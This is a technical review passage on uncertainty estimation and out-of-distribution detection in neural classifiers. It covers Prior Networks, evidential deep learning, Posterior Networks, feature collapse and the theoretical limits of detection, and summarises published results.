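This should help to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. To test it, Malinin and Gales added strong noise to the MNIST digits in both training and testing, and used handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection as unfamiliar inputs. The noise made the digits ambiguous, and the AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584. The AUROC of the Prior Network's differential entropy, which measures how spread out the whole Dirichlet distribution is, fell only from 1.000 to 0.998. However, the same network's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.223, far worse than guessing, so good detection depended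 on the choice of measure as well as the training.

### Forward and reverse divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The forward version, KL(target ‖ output), is large if the output has little density where the target has a lot, so minimizing it pushes the output to cover the whole target. The reverse version, KL(output ‖ target), is large if the output has density where the target has little, so minimizing it pushes the output to stay within the target.

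The order matters most for ambiguous images. Suppose a two-class training set contains many near-identical scrawls, half labelled "4" and half labelled "9", with target parameters of (101, 1) and (1, 101). To minimise the forward loss, a single Dirichlet distribution has to cover both targets, so it spreads towards both extremes, and the best fit has both parameters at about 0.2. Their sum, 0.4, is even lower than the flat distribution's 2, so the scrawl would look less familiar than an outlier. The reverse loss is lowest at the average of the two targets, (51, 51), which represents ample but conflicting evidence.

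In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales identified this problem and switched to reverse KL divergence. The CIFAR-10 error rate was 14.7% with forward KL, 7.5% with reverse KL and 8.0% for an ordinary network. In 2018 they had added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss for CIFAR-10, which kept the error at 8.5%. Part of the reverse loss is a scaled version of the expected cross-entropy from the 2018 evidential paper, and later work proved that several such objectives are equivalent.

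### How far an outlier set reaches

Malinin and Gales call out-of-distribution inputs unknown unknowns. In the terms used here, however, an outlier set consists of known unknowns, because somebody chose it. Whether training on it helps the network detect other unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network generalises. The table gives AUROCs from their two papers. The baseline is the entropy of an ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 rows and an ensemble of five networks in the CIFAR-100 rows. TinyImageNet contains photos of objects, and LSUN consists mostly of scenes.

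| Familiar data | Outliers in training | Unfamiliar test data | Prior Network | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 (unused images) | 0.958 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.985 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.946 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.946 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.848 | 0.789 |
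| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.578 | 0.765 |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the network detected images from three collections absent from training about as well as it detected new images from CIFAR-100, the source of its training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that outlier exposure helps to detect kinds of anomaly not seen in training, and that how much it helps depends on the characteristics of the outlier set.

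In the last row, the Prior Network failed, doing little better than guessing and much worse than an ensemble trained without outliers. The first row uses the same two collections with their roles reversed. Part of the drop is due to a harder task, since CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. But the comparison score fell by only 0.11 between those rows, while the Prior Network's fell by 0.38. The loss and the uncertainty score also changed between the two papers, so the rows are not a controlled experiment. Still, the most obvious difference is that CIFAR-100 supplied the training outliers in the first row, while CIFAR-10 was absent from training in the last. Malinin and Gales attributed the failure to both the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of outliers.

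The perfect score on LSUN may be less impressive than it looks. TinyImageNet and LSUN both contain larger photos that researchers must shrink or crop to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. If this processing leaves similar traces in both datasets, the network could have learned to detect those traces, a possibility that Malinin and Gales did not test.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) uses points in two dimensions to illustrate the underlying problem. A classifier trained to separate familiar points from outliers needs to learn only a boundary between the two groups. This boundary generalises well if the outliers are representative, but if they are skewed, for example because they all lie on one side, the classifier can classify points on the other side as familiar. The paper adds that outlier exposure has difficulty when the familiar data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. CIFAR-100 and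 CIFAR-10 arguably meet both conditions.

Rejecting more kinds of unfamiliar input is not always desirable, either. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated outliers from a simple statistical model of the digits, increasing the variation to produce images at the edge of the familiar data. The resulting network separated MNIST from Semeion, another set of handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 0.997. Semeion differs mainly in lacking a blank margin around each digit. This is covariate shift, and someone who needs the digits read would consider many of those rejections mistakes.

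Altered images can also serve as outliers. In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales trained Prior Networks to give such images the correct label with very little evidence. They made the training images with a simple one-step attack, then tested the networks with a stronger, repeated attack designed to change the label without raising the uncertainty. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the attack's joint success rate, which counts both changing the label and avoiding detection, was 0.25, compared with the maximum of 0.5 against the other defences. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller. Both attacks limited the change to each pixel in the same way, and Malinin and Gales left attacks with other kinds of limit to future work.

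### Making outliers from the training images

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, argued that choosing outliers by hand is often infeasible for images, because the space of possibilities is so large. Their method, later known as EDL-GEN, makes an outlier from each training image. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code (here 50 numbers) and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Similar images tend to have similar codes. The procedure is as follows:

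1. The encoder converts a training image into a code.
2. A generator network sets the amount of random noise to add to each number in the code.
3. The decoder converts the noisy code into a new image.
4. A code discriminator learns to distinguish noisy codes from real ones, and an image discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

The generator is trained to add noise that leaves the code hard to distinguish from a real one but makes the image easy to distinguish. With too little noise, the outlier would be a copy of the training image, and with too much, it would be so different that the classifier would learn little from it. In earlier methods, people had to set the amount of noise themselves. Because every training image produces its own outliers, the generator is also less likely to repeat a few kinds of image, a common failure in generative adversarial networks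 (GANs), which train a generator against a discriminator. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) also uses a GAN to train a classifier that measures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### One yes-or-no question per class

EDL-GEN also changes the classifier's loss. Each output answers a separate question, such as "is this a 4 or an outlier?", through the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts a score into a probability of "yes". The loss is

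−Σₖ [ average of log σ(zₖ) over images of class k + average of log(1 − σ(zₖ)) over outliers ]

If training uses equal numbers of class images and outliers, exp(zₖ) approximates the density of class k images around the input divided by the density of outliers there. EDL-GEN uses this ratio as the evidence for class k and adds 1 to get the Dirichlet parameter. An image in a region where 4s are 50 times as dense as outliers should receive 50 units of evidence for "4", and one in a region where outliers are 100 times as dense as 4s should receive 0.01.

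This gives evidence a clearer meaning than in the 2018 method, but only near the training images or the generated outliers. Far from both, the two densities are close to zero and the training data barely constrain their ratio. In a two-dimensional example, the generated points surround the training data, and the classifier is confident only near the data. Surrounding a set of images is much harder because each image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

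The question for "9" compares 9s only with outliers, so a second term has to limit the evidence for "9" on images of a 4. Like the 2018 penalty, this term measures how far the evidence for wrong classes is from the flat distribution, but it is weighted by the expected probability of a wrong answer, 1 − p̂_c, where c is the correct class. For the earlier image of a 4 with evidence of 5, 2 and 0 for "4", "9" and "7", the divergence over the two wrong classes is 0.43 and the weight is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.17. If the evidence for "4" rises to 50, the penalty falls to 0.03, whereas the 2018 penalty would stay at 0.625. EDL-GEN therefore penalises evidence for a wrong class only lightly when the network gives the right class a high probability.

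Sensoy and colleagues repeated the 2018 tests with the same small network, LeNet. EDL-GEN was 99.3% accurate on MNIST and 83% accurate on five CIFAR-10 classes, the same as the 2018 method, so training on outliers did not reduce accuracy. Its entropy on the notMNIST letters and on the other five CIFAR-10 classes was much higher than that of the Bayesian networks. EDL-GEN also had the highest entropy when one-step attacks caused it to fail.

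Sensoy and colleagues then compared EDL-GEN with six anomaly detectors. They trained on five classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and tested on an equal mixture of those classes and the other five. On MNIST, EDL-GEN had an AUROC of 0.965, against 0.966 for another detector that generates outliers with a GAN. On CIFAR-10, EDL-GEN's AUROC was 0.775, the best of the seven. The anomaly score was again entropy, which is also high for familiar images that the network misclassifies. The network misclassified about 17% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images.

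The unfamiliar classes were absent from training, so this test imitates unknown unknowns better than one that uses test images from the outlier set. But the comparison with anomaly detectors left out the 2018 method, so it is unclear how much of the performance came from the generated outliers rather than from the yes-or-no loss or evidential training in general.

### When the amount of evidence reveals the class

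Methods that train on outliers also differ in the evidence they give familiar inputs. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, trained 90 LeNets on MNIST with the 2018 method, using its log loss. They compared the uncertainty for each digit with its recall, the share of that digit's images that the network labelled correctly. The correlation was −0.998, so uncertainty was higher for digits the network missed more often. The correlation was weaker for EDL-GEN (−0.49) and Prior Networks (−0.40).

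Davies and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict an input's class from the total S alone. On IMDB film reviews, which are either positive or negative, the best classifier was right 94.3% of the time, about as often as the full evidential network (94.0%). Accuracy was 76% on a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 topics and 38% on MNIST, where guessing would give about 10%.

This "evidential signal" was weak or absent in the methods that train on outliers. With Prior Networks, the total predicted the class 55% of the time on IMDB and 15% on MNIST. The outliers were Amazon product reviews for IMDB and handwritten letters for MNIST. EDL-GEN also scored 15% on MNIST. Davies and colleagues did not apply it to text because its way of generating outliers doesn't transfer easily from images.

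The signal is a problem because the total is supposed to measure the amount of support, whichever class it favours. Suppose the network gives nearly every positive review a total of 20 and nearly every negative review a total of 10. With two classes, the vacuities are 0.1 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would send almost all the negative reviews to a person, however ordinary they were. Davies and colleagues attribute the signal to the KL penalty, which removes evidence where classes overlap. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore affects a number meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

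Davies and colleagues conclude that training on outliers explains the difference, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The three methods have different losses, and the experiment did not add outliers to the 2018 method while changing nothing else. A Prior Network's sharp targets also have the same total for every class, which is a simpler reason for it to lack the signal. All the measurements used familiar test data. A weak signal removes one distortion from the uncertainty, but the network could still assign plenty of evidence to unfamiliar inputs.

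### Back to training without outliers

Some of the inventors of the evidential method have since returned to training without outliers. In *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a comprehensive outlier set may be impossible to obtain in practice. They took networks that others had trained with softmax and retrained them on the same images for ten epochs with the 2018 evidential loss.

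The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier fell slightly, from 95.2% to 94.8%. The results imply that average entropy on unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images rose from 24% of the maximum to 58%, while on familiar images that the network labelled correctly it rose only from 3% to 5%. On familiar images that the network got wrong, entropy reached 63%, so high entropy alone could not distinguish an unfamiliar image from a misclassified familiar one.

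They also combined the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier and a CIFAR-100 classifier into one list of 110 classes. Every image is unfamiliar to one of the two, so the combination works only if that classifier outputs relatively little evidence. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with the original networks to 73.5% after evidential retraining. This indirectly suggests that the retraining reduced confident answers on unfamiliar images, at least for two collections of similar photos.

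The larger change affects predictions made with little evidence. In the 2018 method, each class starts with a parameter of 1. The risk-aware version still distributes K units among the K classes, but an extra output layer learns how to divide them for each image, using a table of how serious each kind of mistake is. These units account for a share K / S of the final probabilities, which equals the vacuity. With ten classes, the share is 1% when there are 990 units of evidence and 100% when there is none.

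The cost table for CIFAR-10 assigns 50 to mistaking a vehicle for an animal, 10 to the reverse, and 1 to confusing two animals or two vehicles. If an image is equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes, six of which are animals, the average cost is 20.5 for guessing a particular animal and 6.3 for guessing a particular vehicle, so the learned division should favour vehicles.

The best variant had an average cost of 2.58, compared with 10.37 for the standard evidential network and 4.92 for an existing cost-sensitive method. These averages are apparently per mistake, since the corresponding MNIST figures are too high to be averages over all images. Accuracy hardly changed (72.8% and 72.4%), so the lower average came from less costly mistakes.

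Sensoy and colleagues measured these costs only on familiar test images. The cautious division would help with an unfamiliar image only if the network gave that image little evidence, and the loss still doesn't ensure this. The extra layer is also trained only on familiar images, so its division might not be cautious for an unfamiliar one.

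## Counting nearby training data: Posterior Networks and the limits of detection

Nothing constrains a network's output far from the training data, and in a common type of network, confidence can grow with distance from that data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for softmax classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Posterior Network avoids the problem by using density, and it involves no symbolic rules.

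### Why confidence can grow with distance

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers moves it along a straight line that eventually stays in one region, where each score changes at a constant rate.

Suppose the score for "4" at distance t is 1 + 0.5t and the score for "9" is 2 + 0.3t. With only these two classes, softmax gives "4" a probability of 73% at t = 10 and 99.99% at t = 50. The same happens in almost every direction, as long as no two scores depend on the input in exactly the same way, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

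Their theorem is about softmax, but similar algebra applies to the 2018 evidential network, whose evidence is the positive part of each score. In the example, the two classes have a total of 11 units of evidence at t = 10 and 43 at t = 50, so vacuity falls from 0.15 to 0.04. Vacuity rises to 1 only in directions where every score eventually turns negative.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't move infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It does show that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance. Confidence does fall with distance in radial basis function networks, an older design. Their scores are sums of terms centred on the training examples, and each term shrinks towards zero with distance, so the class probabilities become nearly equal far from all the examples. Hein and colleagues called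 achieving something similar with neural networks a very important open problem.

### Evidence from density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, proposed a network that ties evidence to the training data and needs no outliers. It processes an input as follows:

1. An encoder network converts the input into a short list of numbers, z, known as latent features.
2. For each class, a density model calculates how densely the training examples of that class lie around z.
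3. The evidence for class k is the number of training examples of that class, Nₖ, multiplied by this density: eₖ = Nₖ × p(z | k).
4. Adding 1 to the evidence gives the Dirichlet parameter, as in the 2018 method.

If a class has 5,000 training examples and the density at z is 0.02, the class receives 100 units of evidence. If the density is 0.000001, it receives 0.005. With ten classes and no evidence for the other nine, the vacuity is 0.09 in the first case and 0.9995 in the second.

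Density is the share of a class's examples per unit of volume, so the evidence is the number of examples per unit of volume. Each class's density must total one over the whole latent space. The evidence for a class with 5,000 examples therefore always totals 5,000, and raising it near the training examples lowers it elsewhere. A Prior Network's evidence has no fixed total, so the network can assign large amounts to any region that its training outliers don't cover.

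The density model is a normalising flow, which reshapes a simple bell-shaped distribution in reversible steps. It adjusts the density for how each step changes volumes, so the total probability stays at one. Charpentier and colleagues' preferred version adds 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million in VGG16, one of the image networks they used as an encoder. They trained the encoder and the flows together, using the expected cross-entropy from the 2018 paper and a small reward for spread-out Dirichlet distributions.

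Volume depends on the scale of the latent features, so the evidence isn't literally a count. If an encoder with six outputs doubled all of them, the density and the evidence would both fall by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, even with the same training data. The encoder learns this scale during training.

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) simplified the design in *Natural Posterior Network*. Their network has one density model for all the classes, which sets the total evidence, and a separate output, much like softmax, that divides the total among the classes. If the total is 100 units and the output assigns 90% to "4" and 10% to "9", they receive 90 and 10 units. The network can predict measurements and counts as well as classes.

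The 2021 paper includes a counterpart to the ReLU theorem. Under mild assumptions, multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers drives the evidence to zero. The latent features still move along a straight line, but away from the training examples, so the density falls.

### Results on unfamiliar data

Charpentier and colleagues compared the 2020 design on MNIST with two Prior Networks, one trained with random noise as its outliers and the other with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUPR, with total evidence as the score.

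| Unfamiliar data | Prior Network (noise) | Prior Network (clothing) | Posterior Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese characters | 53.8% | 78.1% | 94.6% |
| Clothing | 72.2% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Japanese characters, pixels × 255 | 8.9% | 9.1% | 100.0% |
| Clothing, pixels × 255 | 9.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |

The last two rows use images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which moves each image far along the kind of straight line in the ReLU theorem. The scores near 9% are so low that the Prior Networks must have given these images more evidence than they gave the real digits. A check of the pixel range could catch this fault, but the test confirms that the density model works as intended far from the data.

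Unfamiliar photos were harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and VGG16 as the encoder, the Posterior Network detected house numbers with an AUPR of 77.7%, compared with 49.4% for a Prior Network trained on noise. Its AUPR ranged from 57.7% to 77.7% across four encoders. With every encoder, the highest expected class probability was a better detector than the total evidence, by 2.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The density model was supposed to improve the total evidence, so the method's advantage over other networks on these photos did not come from that quantity alone.

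To isolate the effect of the density model, Charpentier and colleagues used a table of measurements with 49 columns and left two of its 11 classes out of training to serve as unfamiliar data. The full network's AUPR was 88.7%. It fell to 31.2% without the flows, and to 71.8% when the flows were fitted after the encoder had finished training. When they compared kinds of density model, mixtures of bell-shaped distributions also performed reasonably well, but flows generally did better.

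### Density in many dimensions

The latent space has to be small because density can become tiny as dimensions are added. Take a class of 5,000 examples whose latent features follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With six features, the density at the centre is about 0.004, which gives 20 units of evidence. With 20 features, it is about 0.00000001, which gives 0.00005 units, so even the most central example of the class would look completely unfamiliar. An encoder can compensate by squeezing the features together, and the Natural Posterior Network does so by increasing its evidence budget with the number of features. In the 2020 experiments, too many latent features still reduced performance.

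Another difficulty is that most features are irrelevant to any given kind of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues studied this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class centre, relative to how much familiar features vary in each direction. They used the unfamiliar images themselves to choose the most useful directions for networks trained on ImageNet. This raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average in a test with unfamiliar classes. But the best directions for those classes made the detector worse at recognising textures and nature photographs. Designers therefore can't tell which directions to keep unless they know what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

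### When unfamiliar inputs have familiar features

An encoder can also give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a method that bases its confidence on similarity to the training data, like the Posterior Network, then assigns high confidence to those unfamiliar inputs. If photos of an aeroplane and a dog have the same z, the Posterior Network gives them the same evidence, however accurate its density model is. The theorem for the Natural Posterior Network doesn't exclude this, because it covers inputs whose values grow without limit, and a photo of an aeroplane has the same range of pixel values as a photo of a dog.

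Collapse happens because classifiers can discard much of their input. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this may even improve performance on the training data. In Li and colleagues' experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks, training did not require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs, and the features of unfamiliar dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

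To estimate how much information larger networks lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the networks' features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They called it an oracle because it learned from labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector doesn't have. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on unfamiliar classes fell more than five percentage points short of perfect. They describe this error as irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features. Practical detectors did worse than the oracle, so they missed some of the information the features contained.

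The main remedies make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) lists two. A two-sided gradient penalty raises the loss when features respond too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In a layer that adds its result to its own input, it can also limit how much distances shrink. If the results for any two inputs are at most 0.9 times as far apart as the inputs, the layer preserves at least a tenth of the distance between them.

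*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows the effect in plots of feature density. The densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped unless the network had such constraints. The constraints rely on distances between inputs being meaningful, but pixel distances often aren't. For example, moving a cat slightly to the left can change more pixel values than replacing its face with a dog's. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes feature collapse as a challenge for methods that process each input once.

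### How the detectors compare

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared evidential and distance-based detectors on CIFAR-10, using versions of the image network ResNet-18. The evidential network used ReLU, the log loss and the KL penalty, with vacuity as its score. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an input's features to those of its k-th closest training example. GOEN is Ray's own method. The table gives AUROCs.

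| Detector | House numbers | 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | Random noise | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential network | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Softmax, highest probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| GOEN | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

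The evidential network's average AUROC was 0.009 lower than plain softmax's, and it was less accurate on familiar photos, at 82% compared with 87%. Ray trained each network only once, and the average AUROC of one version of GOEN ranged from 0.921 to 0.945 over five training runs, so the 0.009 difference means little. The comparison doesn't include a Posterior Network.

GOEN also uses the Mahalanobis distance, so the poor result for that measure doesn't show that distances fail in general. GOEN takes features from two layers of the network instead of one and scales them to a standard length. A small extra network combines the distance with two other scores. Ray trained that network on random noise and 5,000 images of house numbers that weren't in the test. Two of the three test columns are therefore known unknowns for GOEN, and only the CIFAR-100 classes were new to it.

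The figures don't support Ray's view that the house numbers are important to the result. A version of GOEN trained only on noise had an AUROC of 0.922 on house numbers, compared with 0.916 for the equivalent version trained on both. Ray also found that a loss term that pulls each class's features closer together reduced the average from 0.948 to 0.937. This fits the idea that discarding variation harms detection, though the difference is again within the range of the repeated runs.

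### What familiar data alone can't teach

All these detectors do better than guessing, but how good could a detector be with unlimited familiar data? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setting, an algorithm trains on labelled examples from a familiar distribution, then must classify new inputs from that distribution and reject inputs from an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for a collection of such problems if, as the training data grows, a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that its available rules allow, at a guaranteed rate for every problem in the collection.

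Their main impossibility result is that detection isn't learnable for the collection of all possible problems, unless the available rules are trivial. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unfamiliar ones evenly from 5 to 15, so a 7 could be either. If 10% of test inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts everything up to 10 and has a 5% error rate. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects everything above 5, again with a 5% error rate. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same rule for both. In at least one case, that rule's error rate will be at least 20 percentage points above the best possible, however many training examples there are.

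AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, but overlap still limits it. The best possible AUROC in the example is 0.875, and it would be the same if the unfamiliar inputs were spread from −5 to 5 instead. But if we don't know which side they are on, no detector can average more than 0.75 across the two possibilities, because any ranking of the numbers from 0 to 10 that raises AUROC in one case lowers it in the other.

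Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions don't overlap. In that case, fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images in the MNIST format. The theory requires a model that can represent almost every way of dividing them into familiar and unfamiliar.

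If the collection contains only a limited number of familiar distributions, each one must have a single rule that works almost as well as possible on its own inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detection algorithm, and that different situations need different ones.

### Gaps and smoothness

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found more favourable conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the required number of examples vary with the problem, whereas Fang and colleagues required one guarantee for the whole collection of problems. The table compares the two standards.

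| What the designer can assume | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with one guarantee for all problems? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
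| No overlap, and a familiar region without holes or dents | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and familiar inputs that have a density | Yes | No |

If we know that unfamiliar inputs are always more than 1 unit away from familiar ones, a simple detector can accept everything within 1 unit of a training example without ever accepting an unfamiliar input. With training examples at 2, 2.5 and 4, it accepts everything from 1 to 5 and rejects the rest. It may reject familiar inputs at first, but these false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region.

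This is a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold, so the theory helps explain why such detectors can work. But the proof requires a gap in the space where the detector measures distance, and feature collapse can remove a gap that existed between the original images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties such as a gap.

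### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues are more critical. They argue that detectors should check whether an input comes from a different distribution, but that most check something else, which often gives a different answer. Distance-based methods check whether the input's features are unusual, and methods based on class probabilities check whether its label is uncertain. ImageNet photos that contain several objects have uncertain labels, and detectors that use class probabilities separated them from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same kind of detector did little better than guessing on pictures of striped textures, because the networks labelled the stripes as confidently as familiar photos.

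Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, so it should avoid the confusion with label uncertainty. But the criticism also applies to epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though more pictures of cats don't make aeroplanes any less unfamiliar. In an experiment with a Bayesian classifier, Li and colleagues found that detection worsened as the training set grew. The Posterior Network's formula has a related problem, because the evidence it assigns at a given density grows with the number of examples in the class. At a density of 0.000001, a class with 5,000 examples receives 0.005 units of evidence, while one with 50 million receives 50. The ranking of inputs may stay the same, but a fixed vacuity threshold would accept the input in the second case.

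They also object to using density itself. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A density model estimates only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, and ranking inputs by that density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more unfamiliar gives 0.92, because it uses the fact that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger, which can't be learned from the familiar data. Ranking by density alone is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, so a designer who relies on it is in effect making that assumption.

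Balachandran (2026) gave a partial response in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, showing that some apparent failures are mistakes in the benchmark. In one case, a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar class, but they were in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

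Balachandran describes this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, which the corrected experiments largely support. Across 19 settings without the mistake, a classifier with access to labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without those labels did as well. On a newsgroup topic about Macintosh hardware, the classifier scored 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

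The argument is a convincing reason not to expect guarantees, but a weaker reason to abandon these detectors. An AUROC of 0.9 can be useful if the inputs in practice resemble those in the test, though we can't be sure that unknown unknowns will.

### Where the missing information can come from

A detector therefore needs information that familiar examples don't contain, such as how large the gap is, which features matter, or where unfamiliar inputs are likely to lie. Representative outliers are one source. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble the familiar classes more than they resemble the outliers. Pretraining on many more classes also generally helps, because the network learns features that a smaller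 task would not require.

Prior knowledge can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Someone who knows that stop signs have eight sides can question a confident "stop sign" label on a triangular sign, even if the training data contained no triangular signs. Some detectors check a classifier's answers against written knowledge in this way. The stop sign rule helps only when an unfamiliar input breaks it and the concept detector correctly counts the sides of a sign it was not trained on.

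## The tests of whether evidential uncertainty means anything

Anyone weighing a written rule against a network's answer needs to know how far to trust the network's evidence. If a network outputs 40 units of evidence for "stop sign", the Dirichlet formulas treat them like 40 observations, but nothing so far guarantees that the number reflects how much relevant data the network has seen. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that under most evidential losses the number can't reflect this. Their argument concerns networks with Dirichlet outputs and no symbolic rules, and it rests on a short calculation.

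### The output that training aims for

Several losses with quite different histories are really the same loss. Shen and colleagues proved this for the Posterior Network, for Belief Matching (a 2020 method that trains Dirichlet outputs with neither outliers nor a density model), and for the part of the reverse-KL Prior Network's loss that concerns familiar data. For an example with label y, each amounts to

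E[−log p_y] + λ × KL(output ‖ flat)

where E averages over the lists of probabilities p that the output Dirichlet distribution could produce. The designer chooses λ, which sets how strongly training pulls the output towards the flat distribution.

Suppose an input x belongs to class k with probability ηₖ. Averaging over the labels that x might have turns the first term into −Σₖ ηₖ E[log pₖ]. Dividing the whole loss by λ, and writing ν for 1/λ, gives

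E[log q(p) − log(p₁^(νη₁) × … × p_K^(νη_K))] + a constant

where q is the density of the network's output. Apart from a constant factor, the product in the second logarithm is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + νηₖ. The expression is therefore the KL divergence between the output and that distribution, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are identical:

αₖ = 1 + νηₖ

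If the designer uses a prior that isn't flat, its parameters replace the 1. Regardless of the size of the training set, training therefore drives the evidence towards the true class probabilities multiplied by ν, a number the designer picked.

The table shows the target for two classes with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the lists of class probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution could produce, and its correct value here is 0.33.

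| λ | Parameters | Vacuity | Expected probability of the likelier class | Aleatoric uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (10, 2) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | (91, 11) | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | (901, 101) | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Counting labels would also give (91, 11) after 100 labels, 90 of one class and 10 of the other. After 10,000 labels in the same proportions, counting would give (9,001, 1,001), with a vacuity of 0.0002. But the network with λ = 0.01 stays at (91, 11) however many labels it is trained on.

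The parameters always sum to K + ν, so the target vacuity is the same for every familiar input. With λ = 0.01, for example, an ambiguous scrawl with parameters (51, 51) has the same vacuity of 0.02 as a clear digit with parameters (101, 1). Memorising the training labels doesn't change this, because the target sum is still K + ν when the network is certain of each label.

The calculation describes the best possible output, which a real network only approaches. It also covers only inputs that the source of the training data can produce, so it doesn't establish whether vacuity will be high on unfamiliar ones.

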